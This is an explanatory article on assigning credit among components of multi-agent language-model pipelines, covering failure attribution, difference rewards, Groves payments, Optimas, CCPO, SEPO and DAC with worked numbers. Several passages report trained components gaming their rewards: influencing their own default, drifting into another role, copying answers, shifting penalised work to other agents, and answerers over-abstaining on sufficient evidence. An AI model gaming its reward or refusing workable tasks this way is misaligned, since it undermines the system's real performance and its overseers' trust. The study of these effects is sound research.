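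Experts disagree about which steps cause a failure, even when they follow the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that results on earlier benchmarks were poor largely because those benchmarks accept only one.

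They instead asked each model for its verdict three times, ranked the steps by how often it flagged them, and compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, a measure of ranking quality used in search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts far better than random guessing did, scoring 0.44 against 0.13 on runs of a hand-built system and 0.79 against 0.31 on the shorter runs of automatically built systems. But correcting a step that experts agree on would not necessarily have saved the run, and some of the experts' disagreement may be error.

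A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause is known and does not depend on opinion. Since each failure has a single inserted cause, a high score would not show that a method can identify the causes of failures in which several components went wrong independently.

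The models in the Who&When, TraceElephant and expert-ranking tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three.

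### Unfamiliar inputs and divided blame

Substitution also has limits, because the next component may never receive the known good output in use. For example, an answerer that normally gets ten untidy passages may do very well with two perfect ones, but the team may be unable to build a retriever that returns only those two. The test then measures the value of a perfect retriever, which can differ greatly from the value of a better one. Nushi and colleagues, whose repairs also simulated perfect components, suggest inserting only some of the corrections to imitate an achievable improvement.

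The substituted text can also contradict the rest of the system. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file by mistake, and an engineer edits the record to remove the deletion. The next agent reads that the file exists and then finds it missing. Its behaviour is then poor evidence of what it would have done without the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the error in such cases, or correcting the record and the environment together.

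Even when every test is accurate, there may be more than one way to divide the blame. Suppose the retriever missed the needed passage and the answerer would have misread it anyway. The answer becomes right only if both components are corrected, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is at fault. Given the same facts, the Shapley value splits the blame equally, while a rule that blames the earliest mistake assigns it all to the retriever.

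Shapley values also depend on what counts as one component. In the upgrade example, the new answerer might consist of a new model and a new prompt, with accuracy staying at the old answerer's level unless both are installed. If the team counts the model and the prompt as separate upgrades, there are six possible installation orders instead of two. In four of them, the retriever is installed before at least one of the other two upgrades and lowers accuracy by 0.03. In the remaining two, it is installed last and raises accuracy by 0.06. Its average contribution falls from 0.015 to zero, even though neither the retriever nor the four measured accuracies have changed.

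## How can each component be rewarded for its own contribution?

Under a shared reward, a component receives the full score even if it contributed nothing or made the answer worse. Engineers can use the same replace-and-rerun test they use to find faults to reward each component separately, based on how much its output changed the final score.

### The difference reward

Suppose component k produces an output y_k for some question, and the pipeline goes on to finish its answer. The training program scores that answer. It then replaces y_k with a default output c_k, reruns the later components and scores the new answer. The difference reward is

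D_k = R(y_k) − R(c_k)

Component k can't affect the default score R(c_k), because that run never uses its output. While the other components' policies stay fixed, the default score has a constant average b, so

expected D_k = expected R − b

Any change to component k that raises its expected difference reward therefore raises the expected system reward by the same amount.

In the passage-count example, a retriever rewarded for recall returned ten passages, although the system was most accurate with five. Suppose the default is an older retriever's output, and the system scores 0.50 with it.

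| Passages returned | Recall | System accuracy | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.450 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.624 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.572 | 0.072 |

The retriever's reward is now 0.124 for five passages and 0.072 for ten. The difference of 0.052 equals the accuracy the system loses by moving from five passages to ten, including the harm the extra text does to the answerer, so no externality remains.

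The guarantee fails if a component can influence its own default. Suppose the default run gives the answerer only the retriever's top passage. A retriever that ranks the useful passage first earns 1 − 1 = 0, because the answer is right in both runs. If it moves that passage to second place, the default run fails, so the retriever earns 1 even though the system does no better.

The guarantee also covers only changes to one component at a time. If two retrievers both find the needed passage, removing either one doesn't change the result, so each gets zero reward. Either could stop searching without harm as long as the other continued, but if one training update led both to stop, the pipeline would lose the passage.

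### Why subtract a default?

A shared reward would also rank five passages first, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. Subtracting the default score is useful because it can remove variation unrelated to component k, such as how hard each question is.

Suppose the pipeline answers 62.4% of questions correctly with five passages and 50% with the default. If the five-passage run correctly answers every question that the default run does, the difference reward is 1 for 12.4% of questions and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.109, compared with 0.235 for the system reward, so a team needs fewer than half as many questions to estimate its average equally well. If success in one run is unrelated to success in the other, the variance rises to 0.485, and subtracting the default score makes the average reward harder to estimate.

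*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared a shared reward with a reward that subtracts a default in a version of the bar problem, where many agents each choose a night to visit a bar that can become too crowded. Both rewards led to the best possible attendance, but the shared reward took five times as long in one setting and more than 30 times as long in another. Subtracting a default should help less in a pipeline with three components, because far fewer agents can obscure the effect of any one of them.

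### Wolpert and Tumer's collectives

The idea comes from research on large groups of learning programs. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to reward each program so that the group does well, without having to model the entire system in detail.

Wolpert and Tumer (2011) applied their answer to data networks in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*. A router that sends its own traffic along the lowest-cost path ignores the delays it causes to other traffic. They illustrated the problem with Braess' paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey worse. In their example, six drivers split equally between two highways, at a cost of 83 units each. A new road then connects the highways. It would reduce a lone driver's cost from 61 to 31, but when all six drivers choose the lowest-cost route for themselves, each one's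 cost rises to 92.

The six drivers' costs already add up to the total cost, so dividing the total among the agents is not enough to align their interests. Wolpert and Tumer require a "factored" system, in which a change to one agent raises its own reward exactly when it raises the system reward. Both a shared reward and what they call the "wonderful life utility" meet this condition. The latter is the system reward minus what that reward would be if the agent's action, and everything the action affects, were fixed at a default value such as zero. In their simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with shortest-path routing than with programs that learned from this utility, even though the programs had only rough estimates of what their actions affected.

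Applied literally, the wonderful life utility formula would achieve little in a simple pipeline. Every later output depends on the retriever's, so holding everything the retriever affects at a fixed value would also fix the final answer. If that answer scores zero, the utility equals the shared reward. Replacing only the retriever's output in the log would be no better, because the final answer would stay the same and the difference in reward would always be zero. The program has to replace the retriever's output with the default and then rerun the later stages.

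### Groves payments

Economists had reached a similar formula while studying how to get honest reports from managers. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of a company's subunits to report accurately to its head and make the best decisions for the whole company. In the standard form, given in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), manager i pays

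payment_i = h_i − value of the decision to everyone else

where h_i depends only on the other managers' reports. After the payment, the manager is left with

net benefit_i = value of the decision to everyone − h_i

This has the same form as the difference reward, since it is the total value minus an amount that the manager can't change.

One version sets h_i to the highest total value the others could get if manager i's preferences were ignored. Suppose a company must choose between suppliers X and Y. One manager gains 10 from X and nothing from Y, while the others together gain 6 from Y and nothing from X. The company chooses X and the manager pays 6, for a net benefit of 4. If X were worth only 4 to this manager, claiming 10 would still secure X, but the manager would lose 2 after paying 6. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) reviews the general theorem that every such scheme selects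 the decision with the highest total value and leaves nobody better off for misreporting.

The builder of a pipeline usually has an easier task than the company's head. Managers already have their own goals, so the company must use payments to change their incentives, whereas a builder can choose what a component's training rewards. For this reason, Wolpert and Tumer argue that designers of learning systems don't need mechanisms to elicit honesty. If language-model agents acquire goals of their own, as Rauba and colleagues argue, the builder's task becomes more like that of the company's head.

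### Optimas

A difference reward needs new downstream runs for every output it scores. Optimas, the tuning method of Wu and colleagues, trains a model to predict which outputs will lead to better final scores, so that most tuning can take place without running the whole pipeline. It works as follows:

1. Run the pipeline up to component k and save the results.
2. Sample two different outputs from component k, for example by making its choice of words more random.
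3. Run the later components on each output, repeating the runs to average out chance, and compare the final scores.
4. Label the output with the higher average score as the better one.
5. Train a local reward model for component k on many such pairs.
6. Adjust component k to raise its local reward, and keep the change only if the final score improves on a small validation set.
7. Collect new pairs from the changed system, update the reward models and choose another component at random.

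Let y⁺ be the better output, y⁻ the worse one, and r_k the local reward. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r_k(y⁺) − r_k(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If the model scores the better output one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The aim is the alignment condition:

if r_k(y⁺) ≥ r_k(y⁻), then expected R(y⁺) ≥ expected R(y⁻)

This comparison omits the default because it would cancel out. The gap between two outputs' difference rewards equals the gap between their system rewards.

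Optimas uses the local reward in different kinds of tuning. For a prompt, it generates several candidates and selects the one with the highest average local reward. For a trainable model, it uses reinforcement learning. To choose among models or settings, it samples an option, favouring those with higher local rewards.

Wu and colleagues tested five systems. In the table, the best rival is whichever other tuning method scored highest.

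| System and measure | Before tuning | Best rival | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation, accuracy | 21.21 | 21.89 (REINFORCE) | 24.24 |
| PubMedQA medical questions, accuracy | 57.46 | 67.93 (LLMSelector) | 69.13 |
| STaRK-Prime biomedical search, ranking score | 40.73 | 41.40 (DSPy) | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA linked questions, F1 | 33.80 | 44.90 (DSPy) | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench programming, pass rate | 36.67 | 35.71 (TextGrad) | 38.92 |

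DSPy and TextGrad tuned prompts. REINFORCE, which trained model weights on the final score, and LLMSelector, which chose a language model for each component, each applied to only one system. Hierarchical behavior cloning trained components to imitate outputs from successful runs, and was never the best of the rival methods. Optimas used about 710 full runs per system on average, compared with 790 for DSPy and 800 for TextGrad.

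The reported average relative improvement over the best baseline is 11.92%, but the calculation for Amazon uses the untuned system, although REINFORCE scored higher, and the one for BigCodeBench uses TextGrad, although the untuned system scored higher. Using the highest baseline score for each dataset gives an average of about 10.6%.

Some of Optimas's gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. Its lead over the next best score was about two cases on both Amazon (99 cases) and BigCodeBench (70 cases). Optimas also tuned more of the Amazon pipeline, since DSPy and TextGrad tuned only the last component's prompt, while Optimas trained the models in the other two components as well. The larger gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are better evidence, though those tests also had only about 100 questions each.

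The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on PubMedQA to 91% on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to score the outputs, was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that judging an output by reading it is a poor substitute for running the rest of the pipeline, at least with that model and prompt.

Another test varied the number of passages returned by the HotpotQA retriever. The local reward was highest at five passages (0.6124, against 0.6117 at ten), while the system reward was highest at ten (0.3645, against 0.3598 at five). Choosing the number of passages by local reward would therefore have lowered the system reward by less than half a percentage point.

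### Why Optimas can stop too early

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas converges to a configuration v* that satisfies

R(v*) ≥ R(v_k, v*_others) for every component k and every alternative v_k

This describes a component-wise maximum. The proof can't establish more because each step changes only one component. In the coordination trap, where both components use the worse of two formats, the downstream runs would correctly label the familiar format as better. The local reward model would learn that preference, and the validation test would reject a switch by one component. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it generally applies to this kind of search.

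The theorem also describes an idealised version of the method. It assumes that each component has a single best configuration given the others, and that every update finds it using correct local rewards. In the experiments, the local rewards misranked about one pair in five. The validation set had only 20 questions, so one question could change accuracy by five percentage points. Optimas could therefore reject a small improvement or accept a change that made the system slightly worse.

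### CCPO

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler comparison for a reasoner followed by an answerer. The reasoner writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the answerer reads the problem and the reasoning before giving the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the answerer solve the problem alone. The reasoner's credit is

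credit = score with the reasoner − score of the answerer alone

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the reasoner's reward is 1 if its text turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if both answers are right or both are wrong. CCPO then rescales these values for training.

The answerer can't have the same kind of default, since removing it would leave no final answer. Its reward is a mixture of the joint score and the solo score. The joint score counts for more when the reasoner has tended to help in the past.

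Li and colleagues trained four pairs of identical models on mathematics problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that samples a group of attempts at each question and favours those that score above the group's average. They also trained the same pairs with ReMA, the shared-reward system in which a reasoning agent often left its steps blank. On the MATH500 benchmark, all four pairs scored higher with CCPO than with the shared reward, by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

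Results were mixed on four other benchmarks. With MATH500 included, CCPO scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it gained 15 points with one pair and lost 12.5 with another. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO also used extra computation for the solo answers, so small differences are weak evidence.

Using GRPO also weakens the case for subtracting the solo score, because GRPO already compares each attempt with the average of the four attempts at the same question. CCPO samples a separate solo answer for each attempt without showing the answerer the reasoner's text, so the solo score doesn't indicate which of the four texts was best. If all four joint answers are right but two of the solo answers are wrong, the texts paired with those two get more credit than the others by chance.

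Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score can reduce noise, but they compare it only with subtracting nothing, whereas GRPO with a shared reward already subtracts an average. CCPO's gains may therefore have another cause, such as the mixed reward that encourages the answerer to solve problems well on its own. An experiment that changed only one component's reward would help settle this.

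### SEPO

The same paper introduces SEPO, which replaces the solo run with ratings. An external checker scores the final answer as +1 or −1. The reasoner and the answerer rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale, and SEPO turns the ratings into each component's share of the credit. It then adds a small bonus or penalty to the checker's score.

Suppose the answer is right and the reasoner is rated as deserving 70% of the credit, compared with an average of 50% over the attempts at that question. With the default settings, the reasoner receives 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.04 and the answerer receives 0.96. If the answer is wrong, they receive −1.04 and −0.96, so the component with the larger share also gets the larger penalty.

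The ratings can have more influence than these small adjustments suggest. If all attempts at a question are right, they get the same score from the checker, and that score cancels out when the optimiser compares the attempts. Only the ratings then distinguish the attempts, and the usual rescaling of rewards magnifies the differences between ratings.

Li and colleagues compared the three rewards using GSPO, an optimiser related to GRPO. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

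| Models | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen2.5 models (1.5B) | 33.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 |
| Two Olmo 3 models (7B) | 60.1 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| One of each | 58.0 | 60.4 | 59.5 |

Neither method was reliably better than the shared reward. The largest gains came when the two components used different models. This difference might make their contributions easier to tell apart, but one such pair is too little evidence to show this.

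### Cost, defaults and staleness

| Method | What it compares an output with | Extra work | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | A default output | A downstream rerun for each component and question | Chance variation in both runs |
| Optimas | Another output from the same component | Downstream runs for the training pairs, and training a reward model | Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly |
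| CCPO | No message from the reasoner | A solo answer for each attempt | Chance variation in the solo answers |
| SEPO | Nothing | Ratings by both components | Ratings that don't match actual contributions |

Difference rewards take a lot of compute in long pipelines because everything after each component has to be rerun. With K components, this adds K(K − 1)/2 component calls per question. If each component takes the same compute, that equals one extra full run for three components and 4.5 for ten. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes C3, a method that samples several messages from one agent in the same context and continues each to the final score. The messages share the same history, so earlier agents can't cause the differences between them. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that C3's compute also grows with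 the length of the run and the number of messages.

Optimas reduces the number of full runs needed by reusing what its reward models have learned. On the Amazon system it needed the equivalent of about 313 full runs, made up of 120 to train the first reward models, 100 to update them and 93 to validate changes. This count excludes the GPU time used for tuning.

As long as a component can't influence the default, the choice of default doesn't change which output a difference reward ranks highest, but it does change how noisy the reward is and what it measures. A retriever might earn 0.12 compared with an older retriever and 0.40 compared with no passages, so Zhang treats rewards with different defaults as different quantities. An empty default may also produce behavior that never occurs in normal use, because the next component has rarely had to work without input. *Collectives for the Optimal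 Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative that compares an agent's action with its average action, which makes learning easier but takes more work to calculate.

Credit can also become stale, no longer fitting the system after another component changes. Suppose a local reward model has learned from the passage-count example that five passages are better than ten. The team then installs an answerer that handles long contexts well. When the needed passage is present, it succeeds 82% of the time with five passages and 80% with ten. System accuracy is now 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656 with five passages and 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704 with ten. The old reward model still scores five passages higher, so following it lowers accuracy by 0.048.

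Changing one component can also make later components' reward models out of date, because those components start to receive unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues update the models with small batches of new pairs and some old ones. In a HotpotQA test, drawing the new pairs from 10, 20, 30 or 40 new questions gave final F1 scores of 0.277, 0.282, 0.266 and 0.253, so larger updates did not clearly help. The old pairs may be misleading, since their labels come from runs of the previous system.

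Difference rewards and CCPO avoid this problem if the program measures both scores on the current system. An outdated default score does little harm because the component still can't influence it, but an outdated score for the component's actual output can reverse the ranking, as in the example.

### Failures that exact credit leaves in place

Even perfect measurements of each component's contribution would not get a pipeline out of a coordination trap, because a component that switches alone does lower the score. They also would not remove the conflict that a component's own penalties can create. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) presents CREDIT, a method that replays runs to check whether information passed between agents improved the later reward by more than the penalty for obtaining it. This discourages useless searches. But if an agent's reward subtracts only its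 own penalties, the agent can still gain by leaving heavily penalized work to another agent. The difference reward does not change this incentive, because it only removes a constant.

A flawed system reward leads to flawed credit. Wu and colleagues found that in one of their systems, a local reward model had learned to score short outputs higher, and the tuned prompt limited the length of the component's output. They attribute this to using F1 as the system reward, since F1 penalizes extra words. Short answers may be what the builder wants, but if users need explanations, credit that accurately reflects the component's effect on F1 will train it to leave them out.

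Exact credit can even reward role drift. Suppose a reasoner writes the answer into a sub-question, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments, and a weak answerer copies it. Replacing that sub-question with a default would make the final answer wrong, so the reasoner earns the full difference reward for doing the answerer's job.

CCPO also cannot distinguish an answerer that uses the reasoner's text to solve the problem from one that copies its final answer. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoner from three trained pairs, accuracy on MATH500 fell by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, which suggests that the answerers used its text. But accuracy would also fall if the answerers had simply been copying. To tell the difference, a builder would need a separate test, such as removing only the final answer from the reasoner's text.

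## Does it help if the answerer can reject the evidence?

In a one-way pipeline, the answerer has to reply from whatever evidence it receives, and a retriever with its own local reward isn't penalized if the reply is wrong. With a return channel, the answerer can reject evidence it rates as insufficient by abstaining or requesting more. A rejection can lower the retriever's reward during training or trigger another search during use.

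### The DAC rewards

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) presents DAC (Divide and Cooperate), a method that trains a searcher and an answerer together. The searcher sends a query, receives three Wikipedia passages and decides whether to search again, up to four searches in total. The answerer receives the question and all the passages, but not the searcher's reasoning. It writes either an answer or "unknown", which counts as an abstention.

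The rewards depend on three values. Let s be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, v be 1 if the answerer abstains, and a be 1 if the answer is correct. Each is otherwise 0. Then

searcher's reward = s × (1 − v)

answerer's reward = s × a + (1 − s) × v

The table compares these rewards with a shared reward for a correct final answer.

| Evidence | Answerer's response | Shared reward | DAC, searcher | DAC, answerer |
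|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DAC removes two penalties that one component would otherwise receive for the other's failure. The searcher keeps its reward when the answerer misreads sufficient evidence, and the answerer can earn its reward by abstaining when the search has failed. The one remaining penalty of this kind is that the searcher earns nothing if the answerer wrongly rejects sufficient evidence. Park and colleagues keep it deliberately, to steer the searcher towards evidence that the current answerer can use.

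The answerer's reward helps explain why a rejection says something about usability. Suppose the evidence is sufficient with probability p, and the answerer would then be right with probability c. Answering earns p × c on average and abstaining earns 1 − p, so answering pays only if

p > 1 / (1 + c)

An answerer that is right 90% of the time on sufficient evidence should answer once p exceeds 0.53, while one that is right half the time should wait until p exceeds 0.67. A weaker answerer therefore rejects more of the doubtful evidence, and the searcher loses the reward for finding it.

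This signal disappears when the evidence is plainly sufficient. Suppose a long set of passages and a short one both contain everything needed, but the answerer is right 60% of the time with the long set and 90% with the short one. The answerer would earn nothing by abstaining in either case, so it should always answer, and the searcher then earns 1 for either set. The 0.3 difference in accuracy is an externality that DAC's searcher reward does not count.

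DAC also credits the searcher for each search, using a form of difference reward. The program runs the answerer on the passages collected so far and measures how much the searcher's reward has changed since the previous search. A search receives 1 if it turns a rejection of insufficient evidence into an acceptance of sufficient evidence, and −1 if it adds so much clutter that the answerer now rejects sufficient evidence.

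### Checking sufficiency by matching words

DAC needs a way to tell whether evidence is sufficient. During training, Park and colleagues used a simple check that counted evidence as sufficient if a passage contained the wording of the correct answer or if the answerer's reply matched it. This check can wrongly accept a passage that contains the right name by coincidence, or wrongly reject one that gives the answer in other words.

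Treating a correct answer as proof that the evidence was sufficient also changes the rewards. If the answerer gives the right answer from memory after a useless search, the check marks the evidence as sufficient and both components earn 1 instead of the 0 shown in the table above. Training can then reward the answerer for ignoring the passages, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments on role drift.

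Yes-or-no questions show another problem. Two passages about Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo can be good evidence for such a question without containing the word "yes". If the answerer wrongly writes "no", the check may mark the evidence as insufficient, and the searcher loses its reward because of the answerer's mistake. If the answerer abstains, it earns a reward of 1 for rejecting good evidence. A more accurate check would avoid this and would work with DAC's formulas, but Park and colleagues did not train with one.

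### Results on seven benchmarks

Park and colleagues trained DAC on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using one model for both roles, and tested it on those two benchmarks and five others. They measured exact match, the percentage of replies that equal a reference answer. DAC averaged 42.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 40.3 for the best other method, and 47.2 with Qwen3-8B, against 45.6.

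These tests disabled abstention by removing the instruction to write "unknown". The scores therefore measure the effect of training with a return channel, not the benefit of refusing to answer. Training for about 100 more steps, with rewards only for correct answers, raised the Qwen3 average by another 0.7 points. This suggests that the switch from training to testing had slightly lowered accuracy.

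Park and colleagues tested which component had improved by giving DAC's answerer the passages retrieved by Search-R1, a single model trained both to search and to answer. With Qwen2.5, Search-R1 scored 39.6 and DAC's answerer scored 41.0 on the same passages. Switching to passages from DAC's own searcher raised the score to 42.3, so the two components contributed about equally. With Qwen3, the answerer accounted for 1.2 points of the gain and the searcher for 0.4.

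DAC's searches were also better by a measure other than the word-matching check. A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient. With Qwen2.5, it accepted 58.2% of DAC's and 54.3% of Search-R1's. With Qwen3, it accepted 60.2% and 58.1%.

### Simpler rewards for the searcher

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen3 with two other searcher rewards. When the searcher earned 1 for a correct final answer, average exact match was 1.6 points lower than with DAC. Search improved more slowly during training, although the answerer did well when the search succeeded. A searcher with this reward sometimes finds the right passages but earns nothing because the answerer fails.

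Related evidence comes from QAgent, the multi-query searcher described earlier. Jiang and colleagues examined a training run in which a single model both searched and answered, and was rewarded for the final answer. At first the model improved at both searching and using evidence, but later gains came mainly from using the evidence better. They therefore added a second training stage in which a frozen answerer replies from the retrieved passages, so the searching model can't raise its reward by becoming a better reader. This was one case study, so the pattern may not be general.

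The other alternative in Park and colleagues' test rewarded the searcher for finding sufficient evidence, regardless of the answerer's response. Search improved quickly, but accuracy on questions with sufficient evidence rose little, and the final average was 2.2 points below DAC's. Much of that gap came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions and where the score was 8.8 points lower, a difference of 11 questions. On the other six benchmarks, the average was about 1.2 points below DAC's, compared with 1.5 for the correctness reward. DAC did better than both alternatives, but the results don't establish which of the two is worse.

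The answerer's success rate on sufficient evidence can fall even when the evidence is no harder to use, because a better searcher also finds evidence for harder questions, which the answerer is more likely to get wrong. Park and colleagues checked this by pairing answerers and searchers from different points in DAC's training. With the answerer held fixed, accuracy was lower on later searchers' successful searches, but on questions that every searcher had solved, it was the same or higher. With the sufficiency reward, the searcher's progress was less closely matched to the answerer's in both comparisons.

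They also collected cases in which an answerer had rejected sufficient evidence, then gave the same answerer the passages that later searchers found for those questions. It abstained less often and answered correctly more often. This is consistent with rejections having taught the searcher to find more usable evidence, but some improvement would probably occur anyway, since only cases where the first attempt failed were chosen.

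### When the answerer rejects too much

Abstaining on insufficient evidence is easy to learn, because the answerer gets the full reward for a single word. When the evidence is sufficient, it gets a reward only if it accepts the evidence and answers correctly. Training can therefore make the answerer over-abstain, rejecting evidence that is sufficient but difficult. The searcher then gets no reward for finding such evidence.

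Park and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond to it, to explain the problem. Evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the answerer commits to a threshold θ, accepting evidence only if its difficulty is θ or less. A helpful searcher then chooses evidence that is sufficient and that the answerer will accept, while a "sneaky" searcher chooses evidence that is sufficient but that the answerer will reject. If several choices work equally well, the helpful searcher takes the easiest and the sneaky one takes the hardest.

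The helpful searcher therefore always chooses difficulty 0, which the answerer handles perfectly, and the sneaky one always chooses difficulty 1. Let α, β and γ be the weights in training of insufficient evidence, the helpful searcher's evidence and the sneaky searcher's evidence. Insufficient evidence is spread evenly over all difficulties, so the answerer rejects a share 1 − θ of it. If c is the answerer's accuracy on the hardest sufficient evidence, its payoff is

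β + α × (1 − θ) when θ is below 1

β + γ × c when θ = 1

Raising the threshold part of the way only admits more insufficient evidence, so the best choice is either 0 or 1. For example, with invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.5 and no sneaky searcher, a threshold of 0 gives 0.8 and a threshold of 1 gives 0.5, so the answerer accepts only the easiest evidence. If γ = 0.6 and c = 0.6, a threshold of 1 gives 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 and becomes the better choice.

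The model also implies that this remedy can go too far. At a threshold of 1, the answerer accepts even all the insufficient evidence, so it never abstains and the return channel carries no information. This all-or-nothing result depends on the two searchers' extreme choices. In a more general version without strategic searchers, Park and colleagues prove that the best threshold never falls as γ rises, and it can rise gradually. Both versions hold the answerer's ability fixed, and there is no proof for either that training will reach the best threshold.

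DAC uses a program instead of a sneaky searcher. The program takes sufficient evidence and adds three low-ranked passages from a search on the original question. The evidence remains sufficient, so the answerer earns a reward only if it answers correctly.

Without these extra examples, the answerer abstained more often when it should have answered, and the Qwen3 average fell by 2.6 points, more than it fell with either of the simpler searcher rewards. The added passages may also help apart from abstention, because practice with clutter can make an answerer better at ignoring it. Training an answerer on the same examples without the option to abstain would help separate the two effects, but Park and colleagues report no such test.

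### DART, M-ASK and S3

Park and colleagues compared DAC with three other systems that separate searching from answering or reasoning. They trained each system themselves and scored the replies by exact match. They also had gpt-oss-120b judge whether each reply was correct, which gives credit for right answers in different words.

*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, which gives the two roles separate weights but the same reward. A single model has two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters. One is active while the model reasons or answers, and the other while it writes a search query. Both are trained on the final answer's score.

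*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents M-ASK, which divides the work among five roles. A planner drafts an initial answer from memory, a searcher writes queries, a summariser extracts evidence, an updater revises a shared list of findings, and an answerer replies. In training, the answerer writes a provisional answer after every round, and the searcher, summariser and updater all receive the change in that answer's F1 score as a reward.

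Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train only a searcher and keep the answerer frozen. The searcher's reward is the answerer's accuracy with the searcher's passages minus the answerer's accuracy with the top three passages from a plain search. This is a difference reward with plain retrieval as the default.

The table gives average scores over the seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5, exact match | Qwen2.5, judged correct | Qwen3, exact match | Qwen3, judged correct |
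|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 45.6 | 55.8 |
| DART | 40.3 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 55.7 |
| M-ASK | 35.1 | 48.6 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| S3 | 14.0 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 48.8 |
| DAC | 42.3 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 57.4 |

S3's exact-match scores are a poor measure of its searches. Its frozen answerer has not been trained to give bare answers, and a reply such as "The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama" does not exactly match "Barack Obama". In their own tests with a Qwen2.5-7B answerer, Jiang and colleagues reported that S3 scored 17.7 on exact match but 56.1 on a measure that accepts such replies, on which plain retrieval scored 48.5. On Natural Questions, S3 had the highest judged score of any method that Park and colleagues tested with Qwen2.5 (64.5, against 60.2 for DAC).

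Park and colleagues' reproduction also replaced S3's training measure with exact match, for consistency with the other methods. The frozen answerer rarely produces an exact match, so the searcher would seldom have earned a reward even when it found good passages. They report that performance barely improved during training, so the comparison is a poor test of S3's original reward.

M-ASK's low exact-match score is also partly due to wording. With Qwen2.5, it was 4.5 points behind Search-R1 on exact match but only 0.4 behind when the judge marked the replies. Chen and colleagues reported an average F1 of 50.09, which can't be compared with DAC's 42.3 because F1 is a more lenient measure and the benchmarks were partly different. In their own test of the rewards, giving every role only the final answer's F1 lowered the average by 3.9 points on questions that need one fact and by 15.2 points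 on questions that need several. This supports giving credit after each search, as DAC also does.

DART is the closest competitor to DAC, and its score depends on how training begins. Li and colleagues reported that DART averaged 42.0 with Qwen2.5-7B on the same seven benchmarks, almost equal to DAC's 42.3. To match the other methods, Park and colleagues left out DART's initial training on examples and its special search markers, and obtained 40.3.

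They then ran DAC and DART with the initial training, the markers and two adapters. With Qwen3, DAC scored 46.1 and DART 45.2, a smaller gap than in the main comparison. With Qwen2.5, DAC scored 44.5, while a version with two adapters but without the initial training and markers scored 39.8. That 4.7-point difference is larger than DAC's lead over DART in the main comparison.

Separate weights and separate rewards can be combined. In DAC, giving each role its own adapter instead of a shared one raised the average from 38.5 to 39.8 with Qwen2.5 and from 45.2 to 46.6 with Qwen3. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to avoiding interference, because the weight changes that improve reasoning are nearly perpendicular to those that improve search queries. But perpendicular changes don't directly oppose each other, so this measurement alone doesn't explain why sharing weights hurts performance.

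### Searching again after a rejection

Park and colleagues suggest that an abstention could trigger further searches in a deployed system, but they did not test this. Their results indicate that the answerer tends to abstain on questions it would get wrong. When they made the Qwen3 answerer reply to questions it had abstained on, it was right 10.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.8% on the questions it had accepted.

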